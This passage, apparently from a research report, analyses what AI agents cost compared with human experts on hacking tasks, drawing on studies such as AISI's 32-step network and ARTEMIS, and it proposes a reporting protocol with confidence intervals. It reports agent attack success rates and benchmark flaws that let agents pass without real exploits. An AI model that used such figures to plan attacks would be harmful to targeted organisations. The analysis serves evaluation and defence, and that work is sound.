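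### The UK institute's 32-step network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated, but did not measure, how long a person would need to complete its practice network "The Last Ones". The task takes 32 steps and involves breaking into a series of machines on a simulated company network and stealing data from a protected database. AISI's estimate is 20 hours, but *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) gives it as 14 hours. At $60 an hour, the human cost would be $1,200 for 20 hours or $840 for 14 hours, which is 30% less.

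The agents' results are measured. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three.

These reports give token budgets rather than bills, but the token price at which an agent and an expert would cost the same can be calculated. If every attempt uses its full budget and three in ten succeed, each success takes 333 million tokens. The agent then costs the same as an expert who takes 20 hours if tokens average $3.60 per million, and the same as one who takes 14 hours if they average $2.52. If six in ten succeed, these break-even prices double to $7.20 and $5.04 (all calculated here).

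For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens without caching. If 92% of the input came from the cache, as in the earlier example, the average would be about $0.50. At these prices, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts would cost slightly more than an expert who takes 20 hours if nothing is cached, and about a seventh as much as the expert with caching. This ignores the higher price of output tokens. Mythos Preview has different prices, so this isn't an estimate of what AISI paid.

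This calculation doesn't work for partial results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the institute groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each milestone reached. In the first test Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, but that doesn't represent 22/32 of the human's 20 hours, because some steps take much longer than others. An attacker who only wanted the data in the database would gain nothing from an attempt that stopped before reaching it.

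Both the agent's success rate and the human estimate are for an easy version of the attack, in which the attacker starts with access to the network and nobody is defending it. A human expert might work faster under those conditions than against a real company. AISI's estimate also doesn't include a failure rate, so this comparison again assumes that the expert always succeeds.

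## What a fair comparison would have to report

AISI measured how its agents performed on the practice network but only estimated the human's time, and most other comparisons also lack measurements for one side. A research team could avoid these gaps by following the protocol below. The first five steps are decisions to write down before the first run, because a team that has already seen the results may choose whatever makes them look better.

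1. Define the unit of output and the test that confirms it. Otherwise a crash in a test program may count as an exploit.
2. Name the population of targets, draw a random sample from it and publish every filter. The one-day study used only flaws that the researchers could reproduce, so its success rate applies only to flaws of that kind.
3. Give both sides the same information, since the CVE descriptions alone raised the number of flaws exploited in that study from one to 13.
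4. Use one stopping rule for both sides. The bill for ARTEMIS covered 16 hours, but only the first ten counted towards its score.
5. Set a budget for each target, in dollars or tokens for the agent and in hours for the person. A low cap can make a solvable task look impossible.
6. Log every run, including refusals, crashes and pilot runs. The $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw was one of about a thousand.
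7. Record input, cached input and output tokens separately, with their prices and the date, because nobody can convert a bare dollar figure to new prices.
8. Record what tools and servers cost. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, this came to more than three times the model fees.
9. Record human minutes by task for both sides, including failed attempts. Checking alone more than doubled the cost of a WordPress flaw.
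10. Have people attack the same targets, time them, and let them use the same tools, including language models. The one-day study's ratio of 2.8 depends on a guess that an expert needs half an hour.

The test in the first step can be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports such an error in CVE-Bench. One kind of SQL injection uses the SLEEP command to make the database pause. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database log, even if the database had never run the command, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks, so its cost per success would have been close to zero.

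For the third step, a team also has to check whether the model already knows the answers. Kassianik and colleagues did this for a public set of questions about investigating attacks by asking models to answer without any tools. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone. A person who had read the published solutions would have a similar advantage, so the team should also ask its testers whether they have read them.

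A tester can attempt each target only once, because a second attempt would benefit from the first. Several testers should therefore attempt each target, and the team should assign targets at random so that the fastest tester doesn't get all the easy ones.

### Two estimates and an interval

The main result should be the total cost divided by the number of targets exploited:

> cost per exploited target = cost of all attempts ÷ distinct targets with a confirmed exploit

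The second estimate shows how much a given budget can achieve:

> success at budget *B* = targets exploited for *B* or less ÷ all targets attempted

Both formulas apply to people as well as agents, with human hours converted to dollars. If several people attempt each target, the team should calculate the human figures for one person per target and average them. Otherwise the human figures would include the cost of several attempts at each target but count only one exploit. The team should calculate the second formula at several budgets, since a single cap can favour either people or agents.

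Each estimate also needs a confidence interval, which the team can get by bootstrapping the targets. If a study has 40 targets, a computer draws 40 times from that list at random with replacement, so some targets appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the agent runs and human attempts for each target drawn, then recalculates both costs and their ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each estimate form its interval.

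Resampling has to draw whole targets rather than single runs because runs against the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Kassianik and colleagues resampled the 39 Cybench challenges and kept the three runs of each together. Claude Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 74.4%, with an interval of 61.5% to 86.3%. Treating the 117 runs as independent would give about 66% to 82%, which is too narrow (calculated here). Resampling the 15 sites in the website study puts its $9.81 per success between about $7 and $17, even if the cost per run is exact (also calculated here).

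A comparison is more precise when both sides attempt the same targets. On Cybench, the intervals for GPT-5.5 (87.2% to 99.2%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (76.9% to 94.9%) overlap. But when Kassianik and colleagues compared the two models on the same resampled challenges, GPT-5.5 was 7.7 percentage points better, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4. An agent and a person can be compared in the same way if they attempt the same targets.

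If only a few people take part, the team should resample them too. Resampling the ten testers in the ARTEMIS study gives an interval of about $65 to $125 around their average of $87 per valid finding (calculated here).

### Two successes in 2,849 runs

Resampling can't put an upper limit on the cost per exploit when successes are very rare. In the smart-contract sweep by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 exploited two of 2,849 contracts at a total cost of $3,476. About 13.5% of resamples would contain neither of those two contracts, and the cost per exploit in those resamples would be infinite. The middle 95% of resamples would contain between zero and five successes, so the interval would start at $695 and have no upper limit (calculated here).

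An exact method starts from the average number of successes across many similar sweeps. A sweep would have a 2.5% chance of two or fewer successes if that average were 7.22, and a 2.5% chance of two or more if it were 0.242. Dividing $3,476 by these averages gives the earlier interval of about $480 to $14,400 per exploit.

The upper limit is 30 times the lower one. If every exploit brought in the sweep's average of $1,847, a typical sweep could make anything from a loss of about $3,000 to a profit of about $9,900. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws, but the team can't count the two models' results as four successes in 5,698 independent runs, because both models searched the same contracts.

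The next table shows how the interval would narrow with more successes if each still cost $1,738. The figures are calculated here.

| Successes | Total bill | 95% interval on the cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3,476 | $480 to $14,400 |
| 10 | $17,380 | $950 to $3,600 |
| 30 | $52,140 | $1,200 to $2,600 |
| 100 | $173,800 | $1,400 to $2,100 |

Ten successes would take about 14,000 contracts. The filters left 2,849 from six months of new contracts, so a team would need about two and a half years of new contracts. Repeated runs on the same 2,849 would show how much the agent's results vary by chance, but not how common vulnerable contracts are elsewhere.

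### Labour rates, price dates and fixed costs

An attacker, an employer and a client need different labour rates, so a study should give its results at three or more. Each rate must apply to the time spent supervising the agent and checking its output, as well as to the human's work. The table does this for A1 (the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration) and the ten testers, showing the cost per valid finding over ten hours if each report takes half an hour to check (our calculation).

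| Hourly rate | A1, prices paid | A1, half those prices | People | People ÷ A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $53 | $38 | $49 | 0.9 or 1.3 |
| $60 | $85 | $70 | $118 | 1.4 or 1.7 |
| $200 | $214 | $199 | $393 | 1.8 or 2.0 |

At $25 an hour, the people cost slightly less per valid finding than A1 at the inference prices paid, but A1 would cost less if those prices halved. At higher hourly rates, inference prices matter less. The ratio of the people's cost to A1's can't rise above about 2.1 at any hourly rate, because each valid finding from the people takes 118 minutes of testing and checking, and each one from A1 takes 55 minutes of checking.

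A study should replace the hypothetical half-price column with costs calculated from real price lists on two dates, such as the day of the runs and the day of publication. To do this, it must have recorded token counts. As the earlier $3.56 example showed, new prices aren't enough to calculate what a newer model would cost, so the second figure should be for the original model if the provider still sells it.

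A fair comparison should report fixed costs, such as building the scaffold, separately, so that readers can divide them by the number of exploits they expect. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from question answering, where spending more on tuning an agent made each later task cheaper. The tuned agent became cheaper overall after 1,350 tasks, so someone with only 100 tasks would have lost money on it.

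### What existing guidance covers

Kapoor and colleagues made an early case for including cost in tests of agents. They compared published coding agents with simple methods, such as calling a model again when its program failed a test. The simple methods were about as accurate as the agents, and one agent cost more than 50 times as much as one of the simple methods. When researchers test agents to help buyers choose one, Kapoor and colleagues ask them to publish token counts as well as dollar costs, so that anyone can update the costs. They also point out that benchmarks leave out people who guide an agent while it works. Their paper doesn't compare the agents' costs with human wages.

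Later leaderboards do some of this. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) dates its token prices and makes them easy to update, but its nine benchmarks cover web navigation, software engineering, science and customer service, not hacking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, lacks comparably detailed costs for each run.

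For hacking, the work of Kassianik and colleagues is the closest model. They capped spending, counted refusals and connection errors as failures, and listed the date of every test, including failed starts. They also priced each paid tool. When their software reused a saved result from a paid database, they counted the full price, which could be $1.29, because an ordinary user would have had to pay it. Their totals leave out servers and the time analysts spend on review, and no people attempted the tasks.

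Two other works deal with whether a result is valid and what it takes to confirm one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues provide a checklist for assessing whether a task can be solved without the skill it is supposed to test, whether success is judged reliably, and whether the results come with baselines and a measure of statistical significance. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met every reporting criterion. The checklist has no item for dollar costs or human labour. Pesoli and colleagues include labour in their cost formulas, but a team would need measured times to use them.

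Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* covers the whole attack rather than just the exploit. It proposes tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. For each difficult stage, evaluators would compare the AI's time with that of a person or an existing tool. They would also measure the AI's success rate, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.

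The stages matter because, as in the QuickJS example, even a free exploit may barely lower the cost of an attack. In DeepMind's own test, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40% of tasks about avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The test produced no dollar figures, though. A team could combine this framework with the cost records of Kassianik and colleagues but would still have to time people on the same tasks.

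### The reporting table, filled in for ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* meets more of these requirements than most studies because ten professionals worked on the same network as the agents. In the table, "not stated" means the paper's main text doesn't give the information.

| Requirement | What the paper gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
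| Unit of output | Valid findings, with a score that rewards exploitation | Number of findings exploited: not stated |
| Choice of targets | One university network, 12 subnets, about 8,000 machines | Why this network: not stated |
| Information | Same type of virtual machine and a university account | One tester explored from outside beforehand |
| Stopping rule | First ten hours count for ARTEMIS; people asked for at least ten | ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours; other agents stopped earlier |
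| Budget | Time limit | Dollar or token limit: not stated |
| All runs | One run per set-up, including refusals | Pilot runs: not stated |
| Model use | $291.47 for A1, $944.07 for A2 | Token counts and price date: not stated |
| Tools and servers | Virtual machines on Google's cloud | Their cost: not stated |
| Labour for the agents | A researcher watched throughout | Hours for setup and checking: not stated |
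| Human time | Periods of active typing | Minutes by task: not stated |
| Human tools | Scanners, scripts and browsers | Whether language models were allowed: not stated |
| Cost estimates | Cost per hour and per year | Cost per finding or exploit: not stated |
| Uncertainty | A warning that the sample is small | Interval: not stated |
| Labour rates | One average US salary, plus the fee paid | Results at other rates: not stated |
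| Fixed costs | A description of the scaffold | Cost of building it: not stated |

Some of the unreported costs could be larger than the published ones. Lin and colleagues also tested whether A1 could find four flaws it had missed, trying each with five levels of hints and allowing up to two hours per trial. They don't report what these trials cost. If all 20 had used the full two hours at A1's usual rate, they would have cost $728, or 2.5 times the bill for its main run (this report's calculation). A full log would list this amount separately from A1's cost per finding, since the trials included hints.

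Lin and colleagues could probably still retrieve the missing token counts, because they used separate billing keys for each experiment.

### Whether the protocol is worth its cost

A smaller study could make a fair comparison affordable for more research groups. The fees for the ten testers came to $20,000, 16 times the $1,236 model bill for A1 and A2. If three people each spent up to an hour and a half on each of the 15 one-day flaws, the work would take at most 67.5 hours and cost at most $4,050 at $60 an hour or $13,500 at $200 (calculated here). Most of the other requirements would only involve keeping and publishing records that a team's software can collect automatically.

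Running the agents can be expensive too. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that a single pass through SWE-bench, a set of more than 2,000 programming tasks, could cost over $8,000 if spending is capped at $4 per task. They suggest this expense is why researchers rarely repeat such tests or publish error bars.

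A team could save money by using fewer targets, but its estimate would have a wider interval. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial test can also cover the wrong groups of tasks. Sampling targets at random from each type of flaw would reduce that risk.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping runs that look certain to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a run's outcome while the agent is still working. This helps rank agents, but it distorts the cost per exploit, because an attacker without the predictor would have paid for the rest of the run. A team reporting that cost should therefore stop runs early only if it treats the predictor as part of the agent and counts any successes lost by stopping too soon.

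Publishing the agent's cost can warn defenders without even a rough comparison to wages. If an agent can exploit a flaw for about $10, defenders should patch it quickly whether an expert would charge $25 or $100. A rough ratio can also be wrong in either direction, because leaving out the cost of checking makes the agent look too cheap, while assuming that the expert never fails makes the human look too cheap.

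A team that only wants to warn defenders could leave out the human comparison group and publish the token counts, prices, and numbers of runs, targets attempted and distinct targets exploited, as Fang and colleagues did for the one-day study.
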